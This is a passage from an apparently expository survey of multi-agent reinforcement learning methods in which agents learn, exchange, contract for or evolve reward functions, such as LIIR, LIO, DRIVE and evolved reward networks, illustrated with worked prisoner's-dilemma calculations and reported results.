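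LIIR outperformed these methods, according to the NeurIPS (2019) meta-review, which summarized the referees' opinions. The referees were less impressed by its novelty, and two of them described it as a straightforward application of the single-agent method to a team. One also pointed out that many of the agents' learned rewards followed overlapping curves, although individual rewards were meant to make the agents behave differently. Some overlap is to be expected among units that see much the same battlefield, but it weakens the claim that LIIR succeeded by giving agents different roles. The learned rewards did make some sense, as they were generally low for attacking when a unit had lost more than half its health.

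LIIR soon lost its lead. *Learning Implicit Credit Assignment for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2020) introduced LICA, a method without individual learned rewards, and compared it with LIIR and other methods on harder StarCraft battles. In a battle of two large units against 64 small ones, LICA reached a nearly perfect win rate, but LIIR learned faster, perhaps because with only two units, individual performance matters more than coordination.

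A simpler method, IPPO, posed a more serious challenge. Each IPPO agent estimates only its own local value function. In *Is Independent Learning All You Need in the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge?* (Schroeder de Witt, Gupta and colleagues, 2020), IPPO matched or beat leading joint-learning methods on the same family of battles with little tuning. Its agents did this without learned rewards or even a shared estimate of the team's return, so although LIIR's StarCraft results show that learned rewards can work, they give little reason to think that a team needs them.

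Researchers still use the basic design. *Constructive Conflict-Driven Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Strategic Diversity* (2025) replaces the separate reward networks with a central module that assigns different rewards to different agents, and trains that module to maximise the environment's reward.

### Looking beyond the next update

LIIR is short-sighted because it evaluates a change in an agent's reward by the policy update that immediately follows. In the worked example, the derivative falls from 0.3125 to 0.0625 if the partner helps with probability 0.1, and to zero if the partner never helps. An agent in the hidden-gifts task is in a similar position while its partner still ignores dropped keys. Making key-dropping more rewarding has almost no benefit one update ahead, even if the partner would learn to use the key a few thousand episodes later.

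Zheng and colleagues tried to learn an internal reward that accounts for an agent's whole lifetime, though only for single agents. The exact meta-gradient would have to pass back through every policy update, and a lifetime can contain thousands. They therefore cut it off after a fixed number of updates and trained another network to estimate the designer's reward the agent would collect in the rest of its lifetime. A network with a memory of the lifetime so far, including earlier episodes, produced the internal reward.

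They trained reward functions over many lifetimes in small grid worlds and then gave them to new agents with random policies. In one world, the agent had to find an invisible goal that stayed in the same place for 200 episodes. The learned reward encouraged new agents to visit unexplored squares until they found the goal, and then to go straight back to it. A standard exploration bonus for rarely visited states kept drawing agents away from the goal after they had found it.

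In another world, the values of three objects changed each lifetime. Object A was worth anything from −1 to 1, B from −0.5 to 0, and C from 0 to 0.5. The learned reward led the agent to A and C in the first episodes, kept it away from B, and then led it to whichever of A and C had turned out better. In a harder version, the objects were in boxes that the agent needed a key to open. Agents that learned from the designer's reward never learned to open a box, while those with the learned reward explored almost optimally.

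In one world, the values of A and C swapped every 250 episodes. A few episodes before a swap, the learned reward turned negative for the object that was currently best. This made the agent's choices more random, so it adapted faster when the swap came. The reward function could do this only because the swaps had come at regular intervals throughout its training. The change in reward doesn't count as a rewrite under the convention that leaves only the reward's own parameters out of the state, because those parameters were already fixed and the lifetime's history was an input to the function.

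To test whether optimising over many episodes mattered, Zheng and colleagues also trained reward functions to maximise the return of single episodes. These reward functions did worse in all three worlds with objects. Trying object A may lower an agent's return by 1 in that episode, even if what the agent learns is valuable in the next hundred, so maximising single-episode return discourages trying it.

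A learned reward can also help train agents other than the one it was learned with. New agents still benefited from it when the researchers reversed the meaning of their movement actions, gave them four extra diagonal moves, or replaced the learning algorithm with Q-learning. The reward remained useful because it depended on the states an agent reached, regardless of how it reached them. Agents that started with an already trained policy instead learned faster when nothing had changed, but did poorly when the actions were reversed.

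This approach would be harder to use with teams. A reward function for one delivery robot would have to work well across whole lifetimes in which the other robots were also learning, and simulating each lifetime means training the entire team. *Black Box Meta-learning Intrinsic Rewards* avoids differentiating through the policy updates by treating them as a black box and learning which rewards lead to good results. The learner still needs enough results to distinguish good rewards from bad ones.

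### Different weights under one team objective

An agent can change how much weight it gives to the designer's existing objectives instead of inventing a new reward term. *Preference-Guided Cooperation in Multi-Objective Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Xia and Herrmann, 2026) applies this approach to teams with two goals, completing a task and saving energy. The designer fixes the weights used to evaluate the team's results. Each agent also has its own weights for the two goals, which change during training.

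A central critic estimates the team's return separately for each of the two goals. For each goal, the method measures an agent's contribution as COMA does, by comparing the agent's chosen action with the alternatives while holding the other agents' actions constant. It then combines the two resulting advantages using the agent's own weights and updates the agent's policy with the combined value. The team plays again with the new policies. The outer step evaluates the new actions with the team's weights and uses the result to adjust each agent's own weights.

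Suppose an action improves the task result by 2 and worsens the energy result by 1. With team weights of 0.35 for the task and 0.65 for energy, the action's combined advantage is 0.05. For an agent that weights the two goals equally, the advantage is 0.5, so the update reinforces the action ten times as strongly. This could help the team if that agent is well placed to move while the others save energy, and the outer step is meant to detect whether it does.

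Xia and Herrmann tested a static version, in which each agent has one pair of weights at a time, and a dynamic version, in which a network produces new weights at every step from what the agent has observed. In the dynamic version, the policy takes the weights as an input, so they still affect behaviour after training. Neither version accounts for effects beyond the next policy update.

The tests used four tasks in which two or three simulated particles moved around a plane for 25 steps. In Spread, the agents had to cover a set of landmarks without colliding, and in Formation and Line they had to arrange themselves in a circle or a row. In Reference, each of two agents knew only the other's destination and had to communicate it. The researchers trained a separate policy for each of 21 settings of the team's weights and measured the hypervolume of the results, which is larger when the policies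 offer better trade-offs between the two goals. The table gives the mean and standard deviation over three runs. MO-COMA is the same method with the agents' weights kept equal to the team's weights.

| Task | MO-COMA | Static weights | Dynamic weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spread | 1570 ± 9 | 1581 ± 30 | 1595 ± 20 |
| Formation | 2179 ± 23 | 2187 ± 8 | 2196 ± 16 |
| Line | 1959 ± 26 | 1957 ± 22 | 1966 ± 24 |
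| Reference | 2567 ± 22 | 2587 ± 28 | 2587 ± 28 |

The dynamic version scored highest on every task, but it beat MO-COMA by just 0.4% to 1.6%. On three of the four tasks, the gain was smaller than MO-COMA's own standard deviation, and three runs are too few to tell whether differences of that size are real. MO-COMA beat the best of the simpler baselines by 4% to 15%, so most of the improvement came from separating each agent's contribution to each goal. The evidence for changing the weights is clearest on Spread, where agents must keep adjusting to one another's positions.

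The agents' weights started close together and diverged during training. Xia and Herrmann could not say whether this reflected different roles, because their tasks were not designed to distinguish roles. Liu and colleagues' finding on specialisation is therefore better supported than any similar claim for this method, though it comes from two simple domains.

### Noise and the need for a team score

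The worked example used exact probabilities, but a real learner has to estimate the meta-gradient from episodes it has played. Suppose the agent uses one episode for the inner step and another for the outer step. If the agent helps in the first episode, the derivative of its new parameter with respect to the bonus is 0.5. If both agents help in the second, the estimated derivative of the team's return is 10 × 0.5, or 5. The meta-gradient estimate is the product, 2.5, with probability one in eight, and zero otherwise. The average is still 0.3125, but the agent would need about 700 pairs of episodes to reduce the standard error to a tenth of that. Critics can reduce this noise, but they add errors of their own.

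The method also needs a team score that a program can measure throughout training. Parcels are easy to count, but someone has to turn a goal such as "don't annoy the people in the office" into a number, and any flaw in that number carries over into the rewards. If the score includes the points for a clear corridor that let the robots score by parking, then a successful outer step will produce internal rewards from which the robots learn to park sooner. Even in StarCraft, where researchers compare methods by the share of battles won, the team reward in LIIR's outer step also counted damage and kills.

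When agents have separate interests, someone also has to choose the team score. In a social dilemma, the designer could use the sum of the payoffs, but an agent that works for a different owner has no reason to accept it. LIO, a method in which agents learn to reward one another, avoids this problem because each agent adjusts the rewards it gives in order to raise its own payoff.

### Moving targets and lost guarantees

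When several agents change their rewards at once, each agent's reward learning depends on how the others currently behave. Suppose that, in the worked example, each act of helping also costs the team 3, so the team earns 4 if both agents help and 0 if neither does. The derivative of the team's return with respect to one agent's probability of helping is now 10q − 3, where q is the probability that its partner helps. Multiplying this by 0.0625, the derivative of the agent's probability of helping with respect to its bonus, gives the derivative of the return with respect to the bonus. When q is 0.5, the result is 0.125, so the agent should raise its bonus. If q has meanwhile dropped to 0.2, the result is −0.0625, and the agent should lower it.

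If both agents help less than 30% of the time, each will make helping less rewarding for itself, and both will drift towards never helping. The outer step adjusts the rewards to increase the team's return, starting from the team's current behaviour, so a learned reward can leave a team at the same poor equilibrium as a fixed one. Liu and colleagues found that learning stayed stable in their two domains even though every agent's reward was changing. This result is encouraging but does not prove that other teams will be stable.

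The proofs for fixed rewards mostly stop applying when the reward changes. Amato notes that Q-learning converges for a single agent in a fully observable environment, provided that the agent explores properly and its learning rate shrinks over time. The proof assumes that the same action in the same state keeps the same expected reward. If that reward changes, the shrinking learning rate that helps the estimate settle also makes it lag. For example, if the learning rate shrinks in the usual way, a robot's estimate of its corridor bonus is the average of all the bonuses it has received. After 100 bonuses of 0.1 followed by 100 of 0.2, the estimate is only 0.15, and it takes another 800 bonuses of 0.2 to reach 0.19.

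Even without learned rewards, teams of Q-learners lack this guarantee, because each agent's partners change their behaviour as they learn. Teams with a shared fixed reward still have a weaker guarantee. If all the agents follow the exact gradient of the same team return in small enough steps, the return cannot fall, and under standard conditions the policies approach a point where no small change improves it. This no longer holds with individual rewards, because the agents follow the gradients of different returns. If one robot's learned term rewards it for being in the same corridor as its partner, and the partner's term rewards it for being in a different one, the first can chase the second indefinitely. The outer step may eventually correct such rewards, but this is not guaranteed, because its estimate of the meta-gradient is short-sighted and noisy.

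Even if the rewards stop changing, a policy that is best for an agent's final internal reward may not be best for the team. Potential-based shaping prevents this mismatch because its bonuses cancel out, but LIIR's learned term can take any form.

Changing the rewards much more slowly than the policies can help, since each policy then learns from a reward that is almost fixed. LIIR used the same learning rate for both, while Xia and Herrmann set the rate for the weights at a fifth of that for the policies. However, the partners' policies still change, and a slower reward takes longer to become useful.

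Another option is to restrict what the agents can learn. In *LIGS*, Mguni and colleagues (2022) describe a system that learns in which states to add rewards, and limits those rewards to a form that leaves the team's best joint policies unchanged. They claim to prove that the system converges to joint policies with higher team performance. They also claim that it succeeds on tasks "previously unsolvable" by multi-agent methods, though that depends on which methods they tried. The restriction does little harm to a team with one shared objective, because the best joint policy is already an equilibrium and the agents only need help finding it.

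## Exchanging and giving rewards between agents

Agents that work for different owners may not accept a common team score, but they can still change one another's rewards. In the simplest method, they agree to pass on fixed shares of their rewards. In other methods, agents reward one another for particular actions, sign contracts, or receive extra rewards from an outsider.

### Fixed shares

In a reward exchange between two agents, each keeps a share s of its reward and passes the rest to the other. The table shows what one agent ends up with after the exchange in a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 3, 0, 5 and 1.

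| Agent's action, partner's action | No exchange (s = 1) | s = 0.7 | s = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate, cooperate | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Cooperate, defect | 0 | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| Defect, cooperate | 5 | 3.5 | 2.5 |
| Defect, defect | 1 | 1 | 1 |

When both agents do the same thing, the exchange makes no difference, because each receives as much as it gives. A lone defector keeps 5s and gives 5(1 − s) to the agent it exploited. If the partner cooperates, cooperating is better when 3 > 5s, or s < 0.6. If the partner defects, cooperating is better when 5(1 − s) > 1, or s < 0.8. Cooperation is therefore dominant (better whatever the partner does) when s is below 0.6. Between 0.6 and 0.8, each agent does best by doing the opposite of its partner, so in equilibrium one cooperates and the other defects.

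Willis, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas*, extend the exchange to n agents. Each agent passes on equal parts of what it doesn't keep, and ends up with

$$R_i'=sR_i+\frac{1-s}{n-1}\sum_{j\neq i}R_j.$$

The self-interest level is the largest share of their own rewards that agents can keep while all of them still prefer to cooperate. It is 0.6 in the prisoner's dilemma above. In any social dilemma with n agents, it is at least 1/n, because at that share every agent receives an equal part of the group's total reward and gains whenever the total rises.

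Agents in larger groups may have to give away more of their rewards. Suppose each of n agents can put 1 into a fund that doubles the money and divides it equally among everyone. An agent prefers to contribute when s, the fraction of its own rewards that it keeps, is below 2/n. Four agents could therefore each keep up to half of their rewards, and ten agents up to a fifth.

In long games nobody can calculate the level this way, so Willis and colleagues estimated it by training agents in three environments from Melting Pot, a suite of multi-agent games. They first trained one agent alone and added others until the environment was full. They then kept training while lowering s in steps, and looked for the largest s at which the group's total reward was not statistically worse than the best total they measured. The test was harder because the agents started with selfish policies and had to unlearn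 them.

| Environment | Agents | Estimated self-interest level |
|---|---|---|
| Commons Harvest | 7 | 0.29 to 0.33 |
| Clean Up | 7 | 0.25 to 0.29 |
| Externality Mushrooms | 5 | None, because it is not a social dilemma |

In Commons Harvest, agents pick apples that regrow only if some are left in the patch. Groups of two to four agents left enough to regrow, but groups of five or more depleted the orchards. When each of seven agents kept a share s = 0.33 of its own reward and gave the rest to the others, together they collected 295 apples on average. At s = 0.29 they collected 540. At s = 0.29, an agent's own apple is worth two and a half times as much to it as any other agent's apple. Even so, the seven agents together did worse than one agent trained alone, which Willis and colleagues attribute to the difficulty of coordinating independent learners.

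In Clean Up, apples grow only if somebody cleans a river. Before the exchange, three agents cleaned at the start of each episode and left as soon as apples appeared. Afterwards, one of them cleaned full time and picked no apples, because it received a share of the other agents' rewards. The estimate for this environment is less certain. Over five training runs for each value of s, the total reward was 4,613 at s = 0.25 and 4,173 at s = 0.29 (p = 0.06). Willis and colleagues treated a total as worse if the p-value was below 0.1. The more common cut-off of 0.05 would have made the estimate one step higher.

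In Externality Mushrooms, agents choose between red mushrooms, which benefit only the eater, and others that benefit the group. Eating a mushroom makes more of the same kind grow, so even a selfish agent gains in the long run from eating the green ones, which benefit everybody. The game therefore only looks like a social dilemma. Five agents trained together from the start did not learn to eat the green mushrooms because the reward for doing so came late, as in the hidden-gifts task. Sharing rewards slightly lowered the group's total.

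Sharing reward equally can make agents give away more than they need to if each agent's actions affect only some of the others. Suppose three agents stand in a ring, and cooperating lowers an agent's own reward by 1 and raises the next agent's by 3. If each agent keeps a share s of its reward and splits the rest equally between the other two, an agent gets back half of what its neighbour passes on, and it cooperates when s is below 0.6. If each agent passes reward only to the one that helps it, the limit rises to 0.75. *Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer* (2023) reports the same two limits for a cyclical three-player prisoner's dilemma. In the symmetrical version, unequal shares do not raise the limit above 0.6.

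### Changing alone

In these experiments the researchers set the share, so the agents never had to agree to it. Agreement matters because an agent that changes its reward alone can end up with a lower payoff. If one agent in the prisoner's dilemma comes to value both payoffs equally while its partner stays selfish, it cooperates with a defector, as the prosocial agent did. Its own payoff falls from 1 to 0, and its partner's rises from 1 to 5.

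If both agents make the change, each earns 3. If only one does, the agent that stays selfish earns 5. Choosing whether to change one's reward therefore has the same payoffs as the original prisoner's dilemma, and staying selfish is the dominant strategy. A reward exchange avoids this by making each agent's change depend on the other's, but only if each can see that the other is bound by the exchange.

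Giving reward away has a different effect from valuing the partner's payoff. If the agent gives its partner half of whatever it earns and gets nothing in return, it still defects, because halving all its rewards doesn't change which action is best for it. But the partner now receives 2.5 for cooperating, which is half of the agent's 5, and only 1.5 for defecting. The gift therefore leads the partner to cooperate, and both end up with 2.5 instead of 1.

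### Learning to pay others

*Learning to Incentivize Other Learning Agents* (Yang, Li et al., 2020) introduced LIO, a method in which agents learn to give each other rewards. It has since become a standard baseline for newer methods. Each agent has an ordinary policy and a separate incentive function, a neural network that takes in the agent's observation and the other agents' actions and outputs a reward for each of those agents, from zero to a fixed maximum of 2 or 3. A recipient learns from the environment's reward plus the rewards the others give it.

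An obvious alternative is to make giving a reward one more action that the policy can choose. This works badly, because reinforcement learning looks for benefits within an episode, and a gift changes the recipient's behaviour only after the recipient has updated its policy. LIO instead adjusts the incentive function in three stages. The agents play, the recipients update their policies using the rewards they received, and the agents play again. Each giver i then changes its incentive parameters η to raise

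$$J_i=\mathbb{E}_{\hat\pi}\left[\sum_t\gamma^t\,\hat r_t^{\,i,\text{env}}\right]-\alpha\sum_t\gamma^t\left\lVert r_{\eta_i}(o_t^i,a_t^{-i})\right\rVert_1.$$

The first term is the giver's own environmental return in the second round of play, after the policies have been updated. The second is a penalty equal to α times the total reward it gave away in the first round. The gradient of the first term passes through the recipient's learning step, much as LIIR's meta-gradient passes through an agent's own learning step.

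In the prisoner's dilemma, suppose both agents cooperate half the time, the recipient has a single logistic parameter with a learning rate of 1, and the giver currently gives no bonus for cooperation. Each unit of bonus would raise the recipient's new parameter by 0.25. At the new parameter value, the recipient's probability of cooperating rises by about 0.24 for each unit of the parameter. The recipient's cooperation raises the giver's payoff by 3 when the giver cooperates and by 4 when the giver defects, an average of 3.5. The giver therefore gains about 0.25 × 0.24 × 3.5 = 0.21 for each unit of bonus.

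The recipient cooperates half the time, so each unit of bonus also takes 0.5 from the giver's reward on average. If this deduction counted in full, the giver would never start giving bonuses. The calculation is short-sighted, because the giver gives up reward now, while the recipient's new habit would benefit the giver for many episodes. In this example, any α above about 0.42 keeps the bonus at zero. Yang and colleagues had the same difficulty in their experiments, where the deduction tended to push the incentives to zero before they could have an effect. In Cleanup, an earlier version of the river game, they set α to 0.0001.

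They proved that two LIO agents converge to mutual cooperation in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, and found the same result experimentally. But the proof leaves out the cost of giving rewards, and the experiment set α to zero. When they paired one LIO agent with an ordinary policy-gradient learner, the LIO agent rewarded its partner for cooperating but defected itself, much like the agent above that gave away half its reward.

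The main test of LIO was a game called the Escape Room. An agent gets a reward of 10 for going through a door, but the door opens only while enough other agents pull a lever. Moving carries a penalty of 1, so the agents at the lever lose reward by helping. The best possible total reward is 9 with two agents, one of them at the lever, and 8 with three agents, two of them at the lever. Over 20 runs, LIO agents came close to both totals. Ordinary learners stayed put or rushed to the closed door. Learners that could give rewards as one of their actions sometimes succeeded, but their results varied widely between runs.

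In five runs of Cleanup with two agents, one LIO agent cleaned the river while the other picked nearly all the apples and gave the cleaner rewards. Together they collected almost as many apples as a centrally trained pair. Yang and colleagues tested the harvester at intervals with scripted partners to see which actions it rewarded. For most of training, it gave far more reward for successful cleaning than for firing the cleaning beam and missing the waste. After 40,000 episodes it rewarded misses too, probably because its real partner no longer missed and it had stopped learning the difference. A partner that learned to fire the beam without hitting waste could then have collected the reward.

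The basic method needs access to each recipient's policy parameters. Yang and colleagues also tried a version in which each agent estimates the others' policies from their behaviour and simulates their updates. This version solved both Escape Room games, but more slowly, and the giver still needed access to the recipient's observations and rewards.

LIO agents cannot reward themselves, because the program sets that output to zero. Yang and colleagues say they did this because they were studying influence on others, and that LIO could be combined with methods for learning one's own reward. They offer no safety argument for the restriction. Self-reward need not grow out of control under LIO's own objective, since the first term includes only environmental reward. An agent that rewarded itself would be learning an internal reward as in LIIR, but to improve its own environmental reward instead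 of the team's.

### When the environment's rewards change

LIO limits the size of its incentives, and other methods use fixed amounts. In MATE, for example, agents exchange tokens with a set value x. In the prisoner's dilemma above, cooperation is the better choice when tokens are worth more than 1. If every payoff were ten times as large, the dilemma would be the same, but the tokens would have to be worth more than 10.

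*Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards* (Altmann, Phan and colleagues, 2026) replaces the fixed amounts that agents exchange with differences between their rewards. In its method, DRIVE, an agent that has done at least as well as it expected sends its latest reward to its neighbours. Each neighbour subtracts that reward from its own average reward in the current round of training and sends back the difference. The first agent adds the lowest difference it receives to its reward, and a neighbour subtracts the difference it sent from its own.

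Suppose a defector earns 5 and sends that number to a partner that has been earning 0. The partner replies with −5. The defector's reward falls to 0 and the partner's rises to 5, so they have swapped payoffs. When both agents cooperate steadily, the difference is zero and each keeps 3. Cooperating now earns 3 instead of 0 against a cooperator, and 5 instead of 1 against a defector. In this game, the swap has the same effect as a reward exchange in which each agent keeps none of its own reward. It works at any payoff scale because the differences scale with the payoffs.

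Altmann and colleagues compared DRIVE with earlier methods in four games, with 20 runs of each. One was the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Two were coin games, in which an agent gained 1 for any coin it picked up, but if the coin was another agent's colour, that other agent lost 2. In the fourth, twelve agents harvested apples. With constant rewards, DRIVE had little advantage over MATE, which was slightly more cooperative in the harvest game. The researchers then made all the rewards grow steadily, grow in steps, shrink towards zero, or rise and fall. Growing or shrinking rewards had no significant effect on DRIVE. Rewards that rose and fell caused brief dips when they came close to zero and the dilemma almost disappeared. MATE lost much of its cooperation in every case but one, and sometimes did worse than agents with no incentives. LIO deteriorated in every game except the coin game with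 four agents.

Many learning algorithms already rescale returns to a standard size, but Altmann and colleagues explain in a shorter version of the paper why this does not solve the problem. With rescaling, the size of its rewards no longer affects a selfish learner, but it still learns to defect. When incentives are added, the algorithm rescales the sum of payoff and incentive, so an incentive that has become too small relative to the payoff remains too small.

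The proof that DRIVE is unaffected by such changes assumes that they apply equally to all agents, as when the price of every parcel doubles, so it does not cover a fault in one robot's sensor. DRIVE also depends on honest reports, which Altmann and colleagues acknowledge as a weakness. Suppose two cooperating agents earn 3 each, and one answers a request with −3 when the true difference is 0. DRIVE's formula then raises the liar's reward to 6 and lowers its partner's to 0. A defector can also decline to send its reward. Altmann and colleagues argue that this brings no stable advantage, but the defector keeps its reward of 5 at least until its partner learns to defect as well.

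### Binding contracts

A contract can bind agents to payments that depend on their actions. In the prisoner's dilemma, two agents might sign a contract under which anyone who defects pays the other 2.5. A lone defector and its partner then each end up with 2.5, as they would under an equal reward exchange, and cooperation is dominant. If both cooperate, neither pays. Each agent has reason to sign because it expects 3 with the contract and 1 without it.

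*Formal Contracts Mitigate Social Dilemmas in Multi-Agent RL* (Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell, 2022) studies a general version of reward exchange, in which one agent proposes a contract before play starts and the others decide whether to accept. Its main theorem is that every subgame-perfect equilibrium is jointly optimal, meaning that the agents obtain the highest total reward available. In a subgame-perfect equilibrium, each agent's policy is a best response from every point in the game onwards, so no agent relies on a threat it would not carry out.

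Intuitively, the proposer profits from a larger total. If an accepted contract left some reward unclaimed, the proposer could offer a different contract that obtained that reward, give the other agents as much as before and keep the difference. The theorem therefore does not guarantee a fair division. In the prisoner's dilemma, the proposer could add a payment of 1.9 from its partner to itself when both cooperate, with heavier fines for defecting. The partner would end up with 1.1, still more than the 1 it earns without a contract, and the proposer with 4.9. The total counts only the rewards of agents in the game, so a jointly optimal contract can still harm outsiders.

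The result assumes that every agent observes the full state of the game and that the possible contracts include the required payments, which generally means setting payments for every combination of actions in every state. A much smaller set of contracts is enough if the proposer can tell which agents departed from the agreed behaviour. In the hidden-gifts task neither condition holds, since an agent can't see whether its partner dropped the key. Something must also enforce the payments. The theorem describes what agents do in equilibrium, but doesn't establish whether learning agents would reach that equilibrium.

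Reward exchange requires much less. The agents set one number in advance, and nobody has to observe or judge their actions, only observe their rewards. The drawback is that the agents share all their rewards, including those unrelated to the dilemma.

### An outside planner

Incentives can also come from an agent that is not a player. In *Adaptive Mechanism Design*, Baumann, Graepel and Shawe-Taylor (2018) added a planning agent that observes the players' actions and gives out rewards and punishments to raise the sum of their payoffs. Like the later LIO, it learns by anticipating the players' next learning update, but it has no payoff of its own.

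They tested it on a prisoner's dilemma, a stag hunt and a game called Chicken, in which each player prefers to defect if its partner cooperates and to cooperate if its partner defects. In all three games, each player received 3 for mutual cooperation and 1 for mutual defection. The players began by cooperating a quarter of the time and played 4,000 episodes. The researchers then switched the planner off and let the players learn for another 4,000 episodes. The table shows the average probability of mutual cooperation over ten runs.

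| | Prisoner's dilemma | Chicken | Stag hunt |
|---|---|---|---|
| No planner | 0.004% | 3.7% | 0.004% |
| With the planner | 98.7% | 99.0% | 99.1% |
| After switching it off | 0.48% | 53.8% | 99.6% |

In the stag hunt, mutual cooperation is an equilibrium under the original payoffs, so the players needed help only to reach it. In the other two games, at least one player gains by defecting once the planner is gone. The figure for Chicken varied greatly between runs, and the players' total payoff there fell only slightly, from 5.995 to 5.728.

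Cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma collapsed even though the planner was handing out very little by the end. At first the planner mostly rewarded cooperation. Once the players usually cooperated, punishing the rare defections took less intervention than rewarding cooperation, and the extra rewards dwindled towards zero. The prospect of punishment still made defection unprofitable, so a planner may be necessary even when it hands out almost nothing.

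These results depend on the planner having exact information about how the players' expected payoffs change with their policies. When it had to estimate this from play, mutual cooperation fell to 61% in the prisoner's dilemma and 52% in Chicken but still reached 96% in the stag hunt, and the planner handed out several times as much reward. Baumann and colleagues also tried a planner that could only move reward from one player to the other. This worked almost perfectly in Chicken and reached 91% cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, but in the stag hunt it averaged 69% and some runs failed. Both players do badly in the stag hunt when both choose hare, and moving reward between them can't make that outcome worse for both.

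### When the giver stops paying

The planner had no reason to cheat the players, because its objective was their total payoff. A giver with its own interests may stop rewarding the recipient once the recipient has learned the behaviour the giver wanted. The master's thesis *Mitigating Exploitation caused by Incentivization in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Chelărescu, 2021) studies this problem in LIO. It measures an agent's exploitation as how much more reward the agent would have received if it and its partner had learned independently, without incentives. The agent's reward includes any incentives it receives.

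The original Escape Room doesn't reveal this kind of exploitation, because independent learners there go to the closed door and lose 1, which is no better than pulling the lever without being rewarded for it. Chelărescu therefore cut the reward for the door from 10 to 1.1. Independent learners then stayed where they were and earned 0. With LIO, one agent learned to pull the lever in return for rewards from its partner. The partner then stopped giving those rewards, but the agent kept pulling the lever at a loss while the partner collected the reward for the door.

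A learner that always does the same thing gets little evidence about the alternatives. In the logistic policy of the earlier examples, the gradient is 0.25 when the agent takes an action half the time but about 0.01 when it does so 99% of the time, so the agent is slow to unlearn a habit. However, in Baumann and colleagues' work, the players returned to defecting in the prisoner's dilemma after the planner stopped. This suggests that such exploitation can end if the recipient keeps learning, though the recipient bears the loss until then.

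To prevent this exploitation, Chelărescu gave agents an action that rejects incoming rewards, though the giver still lost the reward it had offered. This ended the exploitation but also the cooperation, and both agents stayed at the start. The small prize probably made this test unusually hard. The agent at the lever needs at least 1 to make up for its penalty, and the agent at the door can give at most 1.1 without losing out, so only a reward between 1 and 1.1 leaves both better off. With the original prize, any reward between 1 and 10 would do. Chelărescu suggests that recipients could learn when to reject a reward in the way LIO agents learn when to give one, by working out how accepting it would change their own policy, but did not test this.

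In Cleanup, the agent that gave rewards ended up worse off. The harvester, which picked apples and rewarded the other agent for cleaning, ended with about −60, while the cleaner ended with about 100. Two independent learners earned about 5 each. Whenever the harvester tried to give less, the cleaner stopped working. An action for rejecting rewards cannot protect an agent that gives too much. The thesis used LIO's default settings, so the very small cost coefficient may explain why the harvester gave so much. Yang and colleagues had judged Cleanup by the apples collected, which doesn't account for the rewards agents give each other.

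In theory, an equal split fixed in advance would protect both agents. Each would get 0.05 in the modified Escape Room and about 20 in Cleanup, where the pair's total was about 40 if the rewards given and received cancel out. If something enforced the split, both agents would do better than by learning independently, and the giver could neither stop giving rewards nor give away too much.

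## Reward functions that change across generations

Selection can change reward functions without a contract between agents or the derivatives that a meta-gradient requires. Each agent learns its behaviour during its lifetime under the reward function it started with. Between lifetimes, reward functions that led to good results spread to new agents with small changes, and the others disappear. Because selection depends only on the results of a lifetime, it can respond to effects that appear thousands of policy updates later, which LIIR's one-step calculation misses. However, testing each candidate reward function takes a lifetime of learning.

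### Who meets whom

Selection does not automatically favour rewards that are good for the group. Suppose a population plays a prisoner's dilemma in which two cooperators get 3 each, two defectors get 1 each, and a defector paired with a cooperator gets 5 while the cooperator gets 0. Some agents inherit a selfish reward, and the rest inherit one that averages both players' payoffs. After training, the selfish agents defect and the others cooperate. If a fraction x of the population cooperates and pairs form at random, defectors earn 1 + x more than cooperators on average. They therefore leave more copies and the averaging reward dies out, even though a population of cooperators would earn three times as much as a population of defectors.

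The result can change if agents tend to meet their own kind. If a fraction a of pairings are always between agents of the same type and the rest are random, cooperators earn more than defectors when

$$a>\frac{1+x}{3+x}.$$

This threshold is a third when cooperators are rare and a half when almost everyone cooperates.

*Evolving intrinsic motivations for altruistic behavior* (Wang, Hughes and colleagues, 2018) studied this problem with learning agents in the river-cleaning game Cleanup and in Harvest, an apple-picking game like Commons Harvest. In each episode, five agents from a population of 50 played one of the games for 1,000 steps. An agent could also tag another, in which case it lost 1 point and its target lost 50.

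Each agent had a policy network, which chose its actions, and a much smaller reward network with two hidden units. The reward network took in a fading record of what each of the five agents had recently earned. At every step, the record for agent j changed to

$$e_j\leftarrow 0.975\,e_j+r_j,$$

where r_j is the agent's latest reward from the game. The network turned the five records into one number, which the training program added to the agent's own reward. The policy learned from this sum by ordinary reinforcement learning, while the reward network stayed fixed. On a slower timescale, after at least four million steps of play, the program could replace poorly performing networks with altered copies of better ones. It judged performance by a running average of apples collected minus tagging penalties, so a reward network could not raise its own score by paying out more.

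Wang and colleagues varied how they matched agents and whether each agent had its own reward network. In some runs, they grouped agents that had recently been about equally cooperative. They measured cooperativeness in Cleanup by how often an agent had cleaned, and in Harvest by how far its return fell below the group's average. The table gives the group's total reward.

| Matching | Reward network | Cleanup | Harvest |
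|---|---|---|---|
| Random | None | About 0 | About 400 |
| Random | One per agent | No better | Moderately better |
| By cooperativeness | None | No better | No better |
| By cooperativeness | One per agent | Very high | Very high |
| Random | One shared by the group | Very high | Very high |

Under random matching, individual reward networks tended to evolve to reward selfish behavior, as in the prisoner's dilemma example. Grouping agents by cooperativeness solved both games, but only when the agents also had reward networks. Such grouping requires a reliable measure of who is cooperating. Under the measure used in Harvest, an incompetent agent could be scored as generous, because both kinds of agent collect fewer apples than average.

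A shared reward network worked without any such measure. The program kept reward networks in a separate population and gave the same one to all five players in an episode. It scored each policy by that agent's own return, but scored the reward network by the total return of the five. A network that encouraged exploitation gained no advantage, because the victims used the same network and their losses lowered its score. Methods that rely on a team score, including this one, may not suit agents that work for different owners.

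The evolved rewards differed between the two games. In Cleanup, one of the two hidden units had almost no influence, and Wang and colleagues suggest that agents only needed to find other agents' rewards rewarding. In Harvest, the two units had large weights of opposite sign, perhaps because agents also had to discourage one another from taking too many apples. The networks always received accurate information about everyone's earnings. When the researchers replaced recent earnings with each agent's estimate of its future earnings, groups usually did worse and training was less stable, probably because those estimates were poor at first.

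### Capture the flag

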